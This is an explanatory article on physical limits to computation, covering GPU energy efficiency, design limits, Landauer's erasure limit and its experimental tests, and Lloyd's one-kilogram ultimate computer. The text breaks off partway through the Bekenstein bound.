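# Physical limits on computation and the cost of flexible hardware

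## What computing costs in energy and heat

Natural law, materials and engineering limit how much computing a given amount of energy, matter, space and cooling can yield. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat that certain steps of a calculation must release. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts the energy that a modern computer dissipates per logic operation many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above that minimum. Much of the gap arises because chips use energy to move data and use more to stay programmable, so that one design can run whatever software its owner chooses. A chip built for a single job can avoid much of this energy use, but it cannot do anything else.

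### Bits, gates and arithmetic

A bit is the smallest unit of information and is either 0 or 1. Chips usually represent these two states as a low and a high voltage on a wire. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, which takes in one or more bits and outputs another by a fixed rule. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. Nearly all chips today use CMOS, a technology that pairs two opposite types of transistor so that little current flows while a gate holds its state. NVIDIA counts 336 billion transistors in Rubin, its current graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work.

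Gates combine into circuits that add and multiply. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a movable decimal point. A number's precision is how many bits are used to store it. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and take less energy to move.

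Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is energy per unit of time, and a watt is one joule per second. Dividing a chip's FLOP per second by its power in watts cancels the seconds and leaves FLOP per joule, the usual measure of efficiency.

### Why the electricity ends as heat

When a gate changes its output, charge flows from the power supply onto the wire and transistors that the gate drives, and it drains away at a later change. The moving electrons collide with atoms in the metal and silicon and make them vibrate, which produces heat. Each switch produces very little heat, as O'Reilly's *Electrical Characteristics* explains, but a chip has millions of transistors or more, so the heat adds up.

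Practically all the energy a chip uses becomes heat, so a chip that draws 1,400 watts warms a room about as much as a 1,400-watt electric heater. The chip does no mechanical work and stores very little energy, since a memory full of answers holds practically the same energy as one full of zeros. A small part of the energy leaves along cables as signals, which warm the equipment at the far end. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023) starts from the observation that real computers dissipate most of their energy into the environment as heat.

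Every material that heat passes through on its way out of a chip resists the flow. The chip's temperature rise equals its power multiplied by the total thermal resistance. In an example from IEEE's *Power Dissipation*, a device that dissipates 10 watts through a thermal resistance of 5 °C per watt settles 50 °C above its surroundings. To hold a 1,400-watt chip to the same rise, engineers need a resistance of about 0.036 °C per watt, which is 140 times lower. This is why they use large heat sinks and, increasingly, liquid cooling.

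Temperature measures the random motion of atoms and electrons. Multiplying it by Boltzmann's constant *k* (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) gives the thermal energy *kT*, the typical energy of one particle's random motion, which is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This motion can flip a signal whose energy is only a few times *kT*, so designers keep signal energies far above *kT*. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit.

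Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy because of entropy, which here measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. A bit that could be 0 or 1 before erasure is certainly 0 afterwards, which lowers its entropy, but the second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall. As Bennett (2003) states in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, erasing a bit, or merging two paths of a computation, must therefore raise the entropy somewhere else in the apparatus or its environment. A step that can be undone merges no paths, so this particular minimum does not apply to it.

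### Models, training and inference

Several of the chips relevant here run neural networks, the programs behind current AI. A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce its errors. Inference runs the trained network on new inputs without changing the parameters.

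According to NVIDIA, the vast majority of a neural network's computation is multiplying and summing large grids of numbers, or matrices. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use. This regularity makes neural networks a good target for specialised hardware.

### From watts to FLOP per joule

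The MI355X, a GPU that AMD launched in June 2025, is a convenient example because AMD publishes both its power draw and its peak rates at different precisions. It draws 1,400 watts and performs up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Dividing the rate by the power gives about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 0.56 picojoules (0.56 × 10⁻¹² joules) per operation. The same calculation works for the other precisions.

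| Precision | Peak FLOP per second | FLOP per joule | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 7.86 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 18 |
| 32-bit | 1.57 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 8.9 |
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 0.56 |
| 8-bit | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹² | 0.28 |
| 4-bit | 1.01 × 10¹⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.14 |

The same chip is thus 128 times as efficient at 4 bits as at 64, so a figure for FLOP per joule means little without the precision. Most steps down in precision in the table double the rate, but the step from 32 to 16 bits raises it sixteenfold. That jump comes from the fast matrix circuits AMD gave the chip for the short formats that neural networks use. Outside those circuits, the MI355X handles 16-bit numbers no faster than 32-bit ones.

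These figures are upper limits. The calculation assumes that the chip draws its rated 1,400 watts at every precision and reaches its peak rate, which real programs seldom do. The share of the peak rate that a program reaches is called its utilisation. Chip makers also quote "sparse" rates, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. On the MI355X, this doubles the 16-bit figure to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. NVIDIA's specification page for Rubin lists a sparse rate of 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 4-bit inference and a dense rate of 35 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit training.

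Lower precision also accounts for a good part of the progress from one chip generation to the next. According to NVIDIA, its Blackwell Ultra GPU is 7.5 times as fast as the older Hopper. Hopper performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, while Blackwell Ultra performs 15 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers and draws up to 1,400 watts. Of this speedup, a factor of 2 comes from doubling the power and a factor of 3 from the change from 8 to 4 bits. The remaining factor of 1.25 is the gain in efficiency at equal precision.

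Power figures are harder to find for the newest chips. AMD has not published one for the MI455X (July 2026), but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates that it draws more than 2 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kilowatts for Rubin. If that is right, Rubin performs about 1.5 × 10¹³ dense 4-bit FLOP per joule, twice the MI355X's rate.

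### Four kinds of limit

An engineer may say computing is close to its limits while a physicist says it is nowhere near them, and both can be right because they mean different limits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) divides limits into five levels: fundamental, material, device, circuit and system. A coarser division into physics, technology, design and site is enough to distinguish the common claims.

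Limits from fundamental physics apply to every possible computer. They include the Landauer limit, which applies to steps that erase information, and the speed of light. In the 200 picoseconds of one cycle at 5 gigahertz, light travels six centimetres, not much more than the width of a large chip. Most of these limits are very loose. Markov cites two derivations from basic constants that would let Moore's law, the periodic doubling of transistor density, run for another 150 or 600 years, at a time when the industry consensus was 10 to 20. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) calls Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. The older theory dealt with extremely slow processes. Real machines work fast and under tight constraints on what they can do, and such constraints always add heat beyond the bound.

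Each technology also has its own limits, which would no longer apply if engineers found a different way to build a switch. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate a ceiling for CMOS of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. That ceiling is about 650 times the efficiency of the MI355X, based on the rated figures above. The choice of 2023 baseline may partly explain why the two ratios differ, since NVIDIA lists no 4-bit floating-point rate for Hopper, its leading chip that year, and a 4-bit baseline has to be converted from another precision.

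Technology limits deserve some suspicion, because engineers have got round them before. Markov gives the example of printing circuits with light. By the textbook rule for diffraction, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used them for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations, and then for 14, by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right.

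Design limits come from how engineers arrange the parts. Data movement and programmability are the two that recur. When Markov wrote, wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them used 30 to 60 per cent of a conventional chip's energy, and 50 to 80 per cent of all gates in fast chips were repeaters. In AI, the heavier data movement is between the processor and its memory. NVIDIA describes the text-generation phase of language model inference as fundamentally limited by memory.

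The MI355X's memory delivers 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the chip must perform about 1,260 operations on each byte to reach its peak 4-bit rate. One byte holds two 4-bit parameters, and each parameter needs two operations per token. Generating text for a single user therefore takes only 4 operations per byte, which leaves the chip more than 99 per cent idle. A faster multiplier would not help, because memory bandwidth sets the limit. Operators instead serve hundreds of users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it fetches for all of them.

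Every site has limited power and cooling. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of everything else on the site. If a single GPU can draw 2,300 watts, only 200 are left for its share of processors, networks and pumps. The plan relies on power management, and NVIDIA expects that running GPUs at more energy-efficient settings will fit up to 40 per cent more of them into a given power supply. When the supply is fixed, total computing speed is watts multiplied by FLOP per joule, so a slower chip that does more per joule can be the better choice.

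A remedy for one kind of limit does not remove the others. A larger grid connection does not relieve the memory bottleneck, and rearranging a chip does not lower the voltage at which a CMOS transistor switches reliably. Of the four kinds of limit, flexibility affects design limits most directly.

### The scale of flexibility

Flexibility is the range of programs a piece of hardware can run without being rebuilt. The most flexible hardware is the central processing unit (CPU), which reads a stored list of instructions and carries them out. Markov attributes the CPU's commercial success to this flexibility, because a chip with countless uses sells in large enough numbers to repay an enormous investment in design and manufacture. However, for each small piece of useful work, a CPU must fetch and interpret an instruction and move numbers in and out of storage.

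A GPU is also programmable, but it applies the same instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads the overhead of each instruction across them. It works well for tasks that divide into thousands of similar pieces, but poorly for programs that keep branching in different directions.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic blocks whose wiring the owner can change. It can implement almost any digital circuit that fits on it, and Markov counts it among the universal computers, so its place below the GPU is debatable. The reasons for placing it there are practical. Changing an FPGA's task requires designing a circuit, which is slower and harder than writing a program, and the switches that make the wiring adjustable take up space and use energy.

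Accelerators come next. They do one class of heavy computation, such as matrix multiplication, and remain programmable within that class. The fixed-function chip is at the bottom, with wiring that can carry out only a single procedure. Engineers call both of these application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs. Markov cites a machine for simulating biological molecules that ran a hundred times faster than general hardware, but also lists the drawbacks of such chips: design effort, financial risk, a narrow market, and often no way to adopt a better algorithm.

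How much energy a specialised circuit saves overall depends on how much of the job it covers. Suppose one step uses 90 per cent of a program's energy, and a dedicated circuit does that step with a hundredth of the energy. The program then uses 0.1 + 0.9/100, or about 0.11, of its original energy, which is roughly a ninefold saving. Even if the circuit used no energy, the saving would be only tenfold. Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about speed in 1967.

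Real chips combine hardware from different points on the scale between flexible and specialized. Each of the 160 processing blocks in NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has 128 general arithmetic cores and 4 Tensor Cores that only multiply and add matrices, and the chip also has a fixed-function video decoder for a short list of formats. The mix is shifting toward low-precision arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the chip gained its 4-bit speed at the expense of 64-bit and 8-bit integer arithmetic. From AMD's MI355X to its MI455X, the peak 4-bit rate rose fourfold, while the 64-bit rate, which matters for much scientific simulation, fell from 78.6 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second. The MI455X can still run 64-bit programs, but at about a sixteenth of its predecessor's speed.

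## Erasing one bit: Landauer's limit and the experiments

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, arrived at the limit named after him while trying to find the least power a computer needs. The argument for it uses only a single particle and the second law of thermodynamics.

### From two possible states to one

A particle in a box with two wells separated by a barrier can store one bit. The particle represents 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. Surrounding water at temperature *T* constantly jostles it, but the barrier is many times *kT* high, so the particle stays in its well. Erasing the bit means using one fixed procedure that leaves the particle in the left well, whichever well it started in. A procedure that first checked the position would have to store the result, which would leave another bit to erase.

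A system that is in state i with probability pᵢ has entropy S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Before the erasure, each well has probability ½, so S = k ln 2. Afterwards, the left well has probability 1, so S = 0. Total entropy cannot fall, so the water must gain at least the k ln 2 the particle lost. Water at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q. Therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2.

A mechanical calculation gives the same number. When we remove the barrier, the particle moves through the whole volume V like a one-molecule gas, with pressure *kT*/V. We then push the right-hand wall slowly inwards until the volume has halved. The work is the integral of *kT*/V from V/2 to V, which is *kT* ln 2. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work passes into the water as heat. Finally, we put the barrier back and return the wall to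 its place.

At 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use that figure as a benchmark for how many bits a machine could learn per joule, and describe it as far above what hardware achieves. Cooling the computer lowers the limit in proportion to the temperature but saves no energy overall. An ideal refrigerator that takes heat Q from a chip at 1 kelvin delivers 300Q to a room at 300 kelvin, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit.

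### What the limit covers

The limit applies to logically irreversible steps, whose outputs don't determine their inputs. A NAND gate is irreversible because an output of 1 could have come from any of three input pairs. A program also takes an irreversible step when two of its paths lead to the same next instruction and the machine keeps no record of which one it took.

Landauer's limit does not cover reversible steps, and some of these look like erasure. In Bennett's notation, y := y + x copies x into a register y that starts at zero, and y := y − x clears y again when it is known to equal x. Each operation exactly undoes the other, so clearing one of two identical copies has no minimum energy dissipation. Experiments support this distinction. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which charge moved across a resistor without erasing known information and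 dissipated much less than *kT* ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 *kT* that dissipated 0.01 *kT*.

Copying can release almost no heat, but only while there is blank memory to copy into. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a device supplied with n blank bits could record n bits of data while releasing arbitrarily little heat. Recording uses up the blank bits, though, and blanking them again takes energy. Anyone who claims to have beaten the limit therefore has to state where the blank memory came from.

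Erasing a random bit slowly wastes nothing, because it moves *k* ln 2 of entropy from the memory to the surroundings and leaves the total unchanged. In an ordinary computer, however, the bit is usually not random, because the program and its input determine it. Bennett compares erasing such a bit to letting a gas expand freely into twice its volume and then compressing it again. The compression takes *kT* ln 2 of work, which the expansion could have supplied but did not. Bennett adds that programmers can avoid this waste by rewriting any deterministic program as reversible steps, provided that the new program keeps a copy of its input.

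### Measuring three zeptojoules

Experimenters did not test Landauer's principle for half a century because the heat from one erasure, about 3 zeptojoules (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules), was too little for any thermometer they could have used. According to Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, two advances made a test possible. Theorists showed how to calculate the heat from a particle's recorded path and the known forces on it, and experimenters learned to impose forces of almost any shape on a single particle in water.

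Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across. A laser beam switched between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, and the spots acted as two wells. At high laser power, the barrier between them was more than 8 *kT* high, and the bead would have crossed it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds.

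To erase the bit, the researchers first lowered the barrier to about 2.2 *kT* over one second. They then moved the whole cell of water sideways, faster and faster, so that the water's drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well. After 5 to 40 seconds they stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. They repeated each version a few hundred times, with equal numbers of starts from each well, while a camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second. The average heat fell as the push became longer. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 *kT*, close to the predicted *kT* ln 2, or 0.69 *kT*.

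Some individual erasures released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push the bead the right way. The limit applies only to the average. It also assumes that erasure always succeeds, but the bead sometimes slipped back while the barrier was rising. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the limit drops to *kT* [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. In the 40-second runs, about 80 per cent of attempts succeeded, for which the formula gives 0.19 *kT*, and the measured average was 0.26 *kT*. For the figure of 0.72 *kT*, Bérut and colleagues averaged only over attempts that ended in the correct well, which approximates a perfect erasure.

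Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure with a virtual trap. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, every 10 milliseconds. A computer calculated the force that a two-well landscape would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied it. This allowed a barrier of 13 *kT*, high enough to rule out accidental crossings. The procedure lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape towards one well, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. In the limit of slow cycles, erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* of work.

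They also ran a control that was identical except for the tilt. The particle could still cross while the barrier was down, so its final position didn't depend on where it had started. But it was equally likely to finish in either well, so the number of possible states stayed at two. The control took 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT* of energy. This is the best evidence that erasure takes energy because it reduces the number of possible states. It also shows that "erasure" here means resetting a bit to a known value, not just scrambling it.

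Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, used magnets, which are the basis of hard disks and so much closer to computer memory than a bead in water. Each magnet was an ellipse of nickel-iron film less than 100 nanometres across, and its magnetisation settles in one of two directions along the long axis. The 2014 preprint, *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, describes the procedure. A magnetic field across the long axis removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field along the axis set every magnet to 1. A laser spot covering about 10,000 magnets measured their average magnetisation as the fields slowly changed. Plotting magnetisation against field gives a loop for each field, and the difference between the areas of the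 two loops is the energy lost.

Five runs at 300 kelvin averaged 6.09 ± 1.43 zeptojoules, or 1.45 *kT*. This is about twice the limit and exceeds it by 2.2 times the quoted uncertainty, so the agreement is loose. A separate set of runs at 300 to 400 kelvin gave 4.2 ± 0.9 zeptojoules. The researchers attribute most of the excess to manufacturing variations that left the magnets misaligned by about one degree. Their figure excludes the energy used to generate the magnetic fields, just as the bead experiments exclude the energy used by the lasers, cameras and computers. All three tests measure the energy the bit itself dissipates, which is the quantity the principle limits, but no one has yet built a whole machine that uses this little energy per bit erased.

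Quantum tests have mostly used single particles, such as a trapped ion. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) used two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms side by side, each 49 micrometres long. Atoms could tunnel between the clouds until the researchers raised a barrier. They let the clouds evolve for up to 65 milliseconds, then released them and photographed the interference pattern. They reconstructed the quantum state from many such pictures, then treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment.

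The experiment tested a generalised form of the principle. In this equation, the system's change in entropy (in units of *k*) plus the energy passed to the environment divided by *kT* equals the change in the correlations between the system and the environment plus a term for how far the environment has moved from equilibrium. The measurements matched the predictions of quantum field theory. The experiment extends the principle's accounting to complicated quantum systems, but it involved no bits and no erasure, so it does not measure the minimum of *kT* ln 2 again.

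### Why fast erasure costs more

Friction explains why the quicker runs with beads cost more. Moving a particle a distance d in time τ takes a speed of d/τ. Drag is proportional to speed, so the force is γd/τ, where γ measures the friction, and the heat is force times distance, or γd²/τ. For a small particle in a fluid γ equals *kT*/D, where D is the rate at which it diffuses. The extra heat is therefore *kT* × (d²/D)/τ, and d²/D is roughly the time the particle would take to drift from one well to the other unaided. The full cost has the form

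W = *kT* (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is a time comparable to that drift. According to Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, theorists have proved that the best possible procedure follows this formula when friction dominates the motion and the memory ends in equilibrium. Without the second condition, B can be up to four times smaller for fast erasures.

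B is also the erasure time at which the extra energy equals 1 *kT*, and it varies enormously between devices. Barros and colleagues used a cantilever, a microscopic springboard that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second, and created the two wells with electrical feedback. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing* (2023) gives a value of B for molecular magnets at about 1 kelvin, the lowest value its authors knew of.

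| Memory | B | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Particle in a feedback trap | about 21 seconds | Jun and colleagues |
| Bead in a laser trap | about 8 seconds | Bérut and colleagues |
| Cantilever in air | about 4 milliseconds | Barros and colleagues |
| Molecular magnets near 1 kelvin | about 0.8 microseconds | *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing* |

If the formula still held at such speeds, erasing a molecular magnet in one nanosecond would require about 800 *kT*. For present electronic computers, the 2023 paper uses a representative value of 2.3 seconds per operation. At a billion sequential operations per second, each operation then requires 2.3 billion *kT*, or about 10 picojoules, which makes the ln 2 term negligible. Quantum mechanics may set a minimum about 13 orders of magnitude lower, but according to the paper, no known proposal for a device would come near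 it.

The extra heat per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. Ten devices that each run at a tenth of the speed can therefore finish a divisible job in the same time as one fast device, with a tenth of the extra heat per operation. This requires ten times the hardware, and a job whose steps must follow one another gains nothing from the additional devices.

The formula no longer holds when erasure is too fast for the memory to exchange heat with its surroundings, which takes about 2 milliseconds for the cantilever. Squeezing two wells into one then doubles the memory's temperature because the heat can't escape in time. The squeezing takes *kT* of work on average instead of *kT* ln 2, and moving the wells takes additional work. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network, by a process that imitates evolution, to find better procedures for this regime. When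 the whole erasure had to fit into one vibration, the learned procedure needed a quarter of the work of a simple one. At these speeds the learned procedures failed in 0.1% to 1% of attempts, while the simple procedure became useless.

### The charge of circularity

The sharpest criticism of the principle grew out of an older puzzle, Maxwell's demon. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the idea to one molecule in a cylinder. A demon that knows which half the molecule is in can let it push a piston and collect *kT* ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat. The second law forbids a machine that does only this, so another step must use up the work gained. Bennett argued that this step is erasing the demon's memory, which has to be done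 before the next cycle.

In 1999 the philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton objected that this explanation is circular. If the demon is subject to the second law, it must fail, and Landauer's principle adds nothing. If it is not, the principle cannot show that it fails, because the standard proofs of the principle rely on the second law. The two-well derivation is open to this objection because it assumes that total entropy cannot fall.

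Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit. He grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as a useful explanation of why the demon fails. In 2007, James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman replied with an argument that explicitly assumes the second law, in the form that no process can have the sole effect of turning heat into work. They defined precisely what it means for a physical device to carry out a logical operation, then argued that any device for a logically irreversible operation must be thermodynamically irreversible too. Using the principle to defend the second law therefore remains circular. The circularity hardly matters for the limits of computers, because a consequence of the second law is as secure as the law itself.

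Earman and Norton also described a demon that seems to avoid erasure. Its program has one routine for a molecule on the left and another for a molecule on the right. Each routine is reversible and ends with the memory in its starting state. Bennett replied that both routines return to the same first instruction, so two paths merge there and the demon dissipates *kT* ln 2. Others still attribute the dissipation to a different step, such as measurement in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025).

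The objection has since changed. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, accepts that what he calls strong erasure must create entropy. In strong erasure, a single procedure resets the bit and leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit was. This cannot be thermodynamically reversible, because the reverse process would have to take one state to two different ones. Weak erasure, which may leave a trace in the surroundings, need not create entropy. Norton's example is to turn Szilard's cylinder by ninety degrees, so that left and right become up and down and the vertical position holds the bit instead of the horizontal one. Bennett would say that the data has only moved, and Norton concedes that he knows of no procedure for the interesting case, in which the trace is a slight difference in heating.

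Norton also denies that a bit of unknown value has an extra *k* ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy, because the particle is in one well or the other whether or not anyone knows which. He further argues that overcoming random motion creates the most entropy at this scale. In his approach, the probability of a state is proportional to the number of microscopic arrangements that realise it, and entropy is *k* times the logarithm of that number. To make a finished step 1,000 times as likely as a return to the start, a device must therefore create *k* ln 1,000 of entropy, or about 6.9*k*, which is ten times Landauer's amount. The experiments do not refute this, because they did not count what their control equipment dissipated. If Norton is right, a complete machine with reliable steps must dissipate more than *kT* ln 2 per step, though the minimum is still tiny by the standards of present chips.

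### A limit for a whole algorithm

Landauer's argument deals with one bit and unlimited time. Stochastic thermodynamics, the theory behind the experiments, follows the probabilities of a system's states as they change at any speed. David Wolpert and others have applied it to computers. Suppose a device takes in data, keeps only its output and resets everything else. The least heat it can release is then

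Q ≥ *kT* ln 2 × (H_in − H_out)

where H, the entropy in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p. A NAND gate with random inputs takes in 2 bits of entropy. Its output is 1 three times out of four, which amounts to 0.81 bits. The gate loses 1.19 bits, so its limit is 1.19 times *kT* ln 2.

The theory also identifies heat losses above this minimum. Any physical device has some distribution of inputs for which it wastes the least energy, and it creates extra entropy when the actual inputs follow another. Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky derived a formula for this mismatch cost. For example, a device that erases random bits at exactly the Landauer limit still releases *kT* ln 2 of heat per bit when every input is 1. These inputs have no entropy, so the minimum is zero and all of the heat is mismatch cost, which agrees with Bennett's account of erasing known data.

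*The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) calculates Landauer's limit for a complete algorithm, which fits a straight line through the origin to n noisy data points (x, y). The best slope is the sum of all the products xy divided by the sum of all the x². The computer keeps the slope and discards the data, so the limit is *kT* ln 2 times the difference between the entropy of the data and the entropy of the slope.

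If x follows a bell curve centred on zero, storing it as a floating-point number with p significant binary digits gives it an entropy of about p + 2.46 bits. A pair (x, y) has twice that entropy, minus ½ log₂(1 + SNR) because x partly predicts y. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variation in y due to x divided by the variation due to noise. In the standard 32-bit format p is 24, so at an SNR of 1 each pair has about 52.4 bits. A thousand pairs have about 52,400 bits and the slope only about 20, so Landauer's limit for reducing the pairs to the slope is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules at 300 kelvin.

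The minimum energy therefore grows almost in proportion to the amount of data, and about 90 per cent of it comes from the significant digits. Going from 24 digits to the 11 of a common 16-bit format would roughly halve it. Cleaner data lowers it slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, which improves the slope step by step from small batches and is a simple form of how neural networks learn, likewise has a minimum energy proportional to the number of data points it uses. Applying the finished line to a new x has a limit close to zero, because multiplying by a known slope can be undone, apart from rounding. D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect this to change in models with many parameters, where the output no longer determines the input.

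A computer that kept its data, or cleared its working copy against another copy, would avoid most of the calculated energy use. The calculation also leaves out all intermediate steps, which can only add to the total, and the mismatch cost, which depends on the hardware. Finding the ideal input distribution exactly would require searching over probabilities for 2³² states for a single 32-bit number, so the paper offers a way to calculate a lower bound on the mismatch cost using a smaller family of distributions.

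Real chips use far more energy than this limit. The fit takes about four floating-point operations per point, and AMD's MI355X uses 8.9 picojoules per 32-bit operation. Fitting a thousand points therefore takes about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, roughly 240 million times the minimum.

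## A one-kilogram computer at the limits of quantum mechanics and gravity

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated the maximum speed and storage capacity of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Landauer's limit sets no maximum on either. Lloyd ignored how anyone might build the machine and based his calculation on four constants of nature: the speed of light *c*, Planck's constant *h*, the gravitational constant *G* and Boltzmann's constant *k*.

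### Energy and speed

Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A bit needs two such states, one for 0 and one for 1, so flipping it takes at least as long as the system needs to pass from one state to an orthogonal one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that this time t obeys

t ≥ *h*/4E

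where E is the system's average energy above the lowest energy it can have.

The reason lies in how quantum states change. A state of exact energy E has a phase, an angle that turns E/*h* times per second. This phase alone has no observable effect, so a system with one exact energy never changes. A system can change only if it is in a superposition, a combination of states with different energies, whose phases turn at different rates. For example, an equal combination of energy 0 and energy 2E has average energy E. The second phase gains 2E/*h* turns per second on the first, so after *h*/4E seconds it is half a turn ahead, and the system is in a state orthogonal to its initial one. This time gets shorter as the energy increases.

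This example reaches the limit exactly. Earlier theorems limited speed only by the spread of a system's energies, so they did not rule out that a state with a small average energy E and a huge spread could change arbitrarily fast. The 1998 proof rules this out in a few lines. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/*h*), where pₙ is the probability of energy Eₙ. Because cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for all x ≥ 0, the real part of the overlap is at least 1 − 4Et/*h* plus 2/π times the imaginary part. If the two states are orthogonal, both parts are zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/*h*, which means t ≥ *h*/(4E).

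A system that runs through a long sequence of different states, instead of flipping between two, can change at most at half this rate, or about 3 × 10³³ times per second for each joule. Noise lowers the rate further. Thermal noise gives a system some probability of being in each of its possible states, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that such a system can never quite reach the limit.

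Lloyd counts all the energy in the kilogram, including the energy of its mass. By E = *mc*², that is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and 4E/*h* comes to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Adding logic gates does not raise the total rate, because each gate then gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

Hans Bremermann had reached a similar number in 1962 for the rate at which matter can process or transmit bits. Bremermann's limit is E/*h*, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. He based it on a rough argument from the uncertainty principle, which critics said he had misread. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) describes it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that Margolus and Levitin later refined.

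### Memory and the Bekenstein bound

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits and has a maximum entropy of *k* ln N, so the most it can store is its maximum entropy divided by *k* ln 2. A kilogram of matter in a litre reaches its maximum entropy only if it all turns into radiation. Lloyd estimated this maximum by treating the litre as a box full of light. Light with the kilogram's energy E in that volume has a temperature T of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin and an entropy of 4E/3T, which gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other kinds of particle would add to this, but 10,000 times as many kinds would give only 10 times the memory.

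Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit in 1981. For any system of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R,

S ≤ 2π*k*RE/*ħc*

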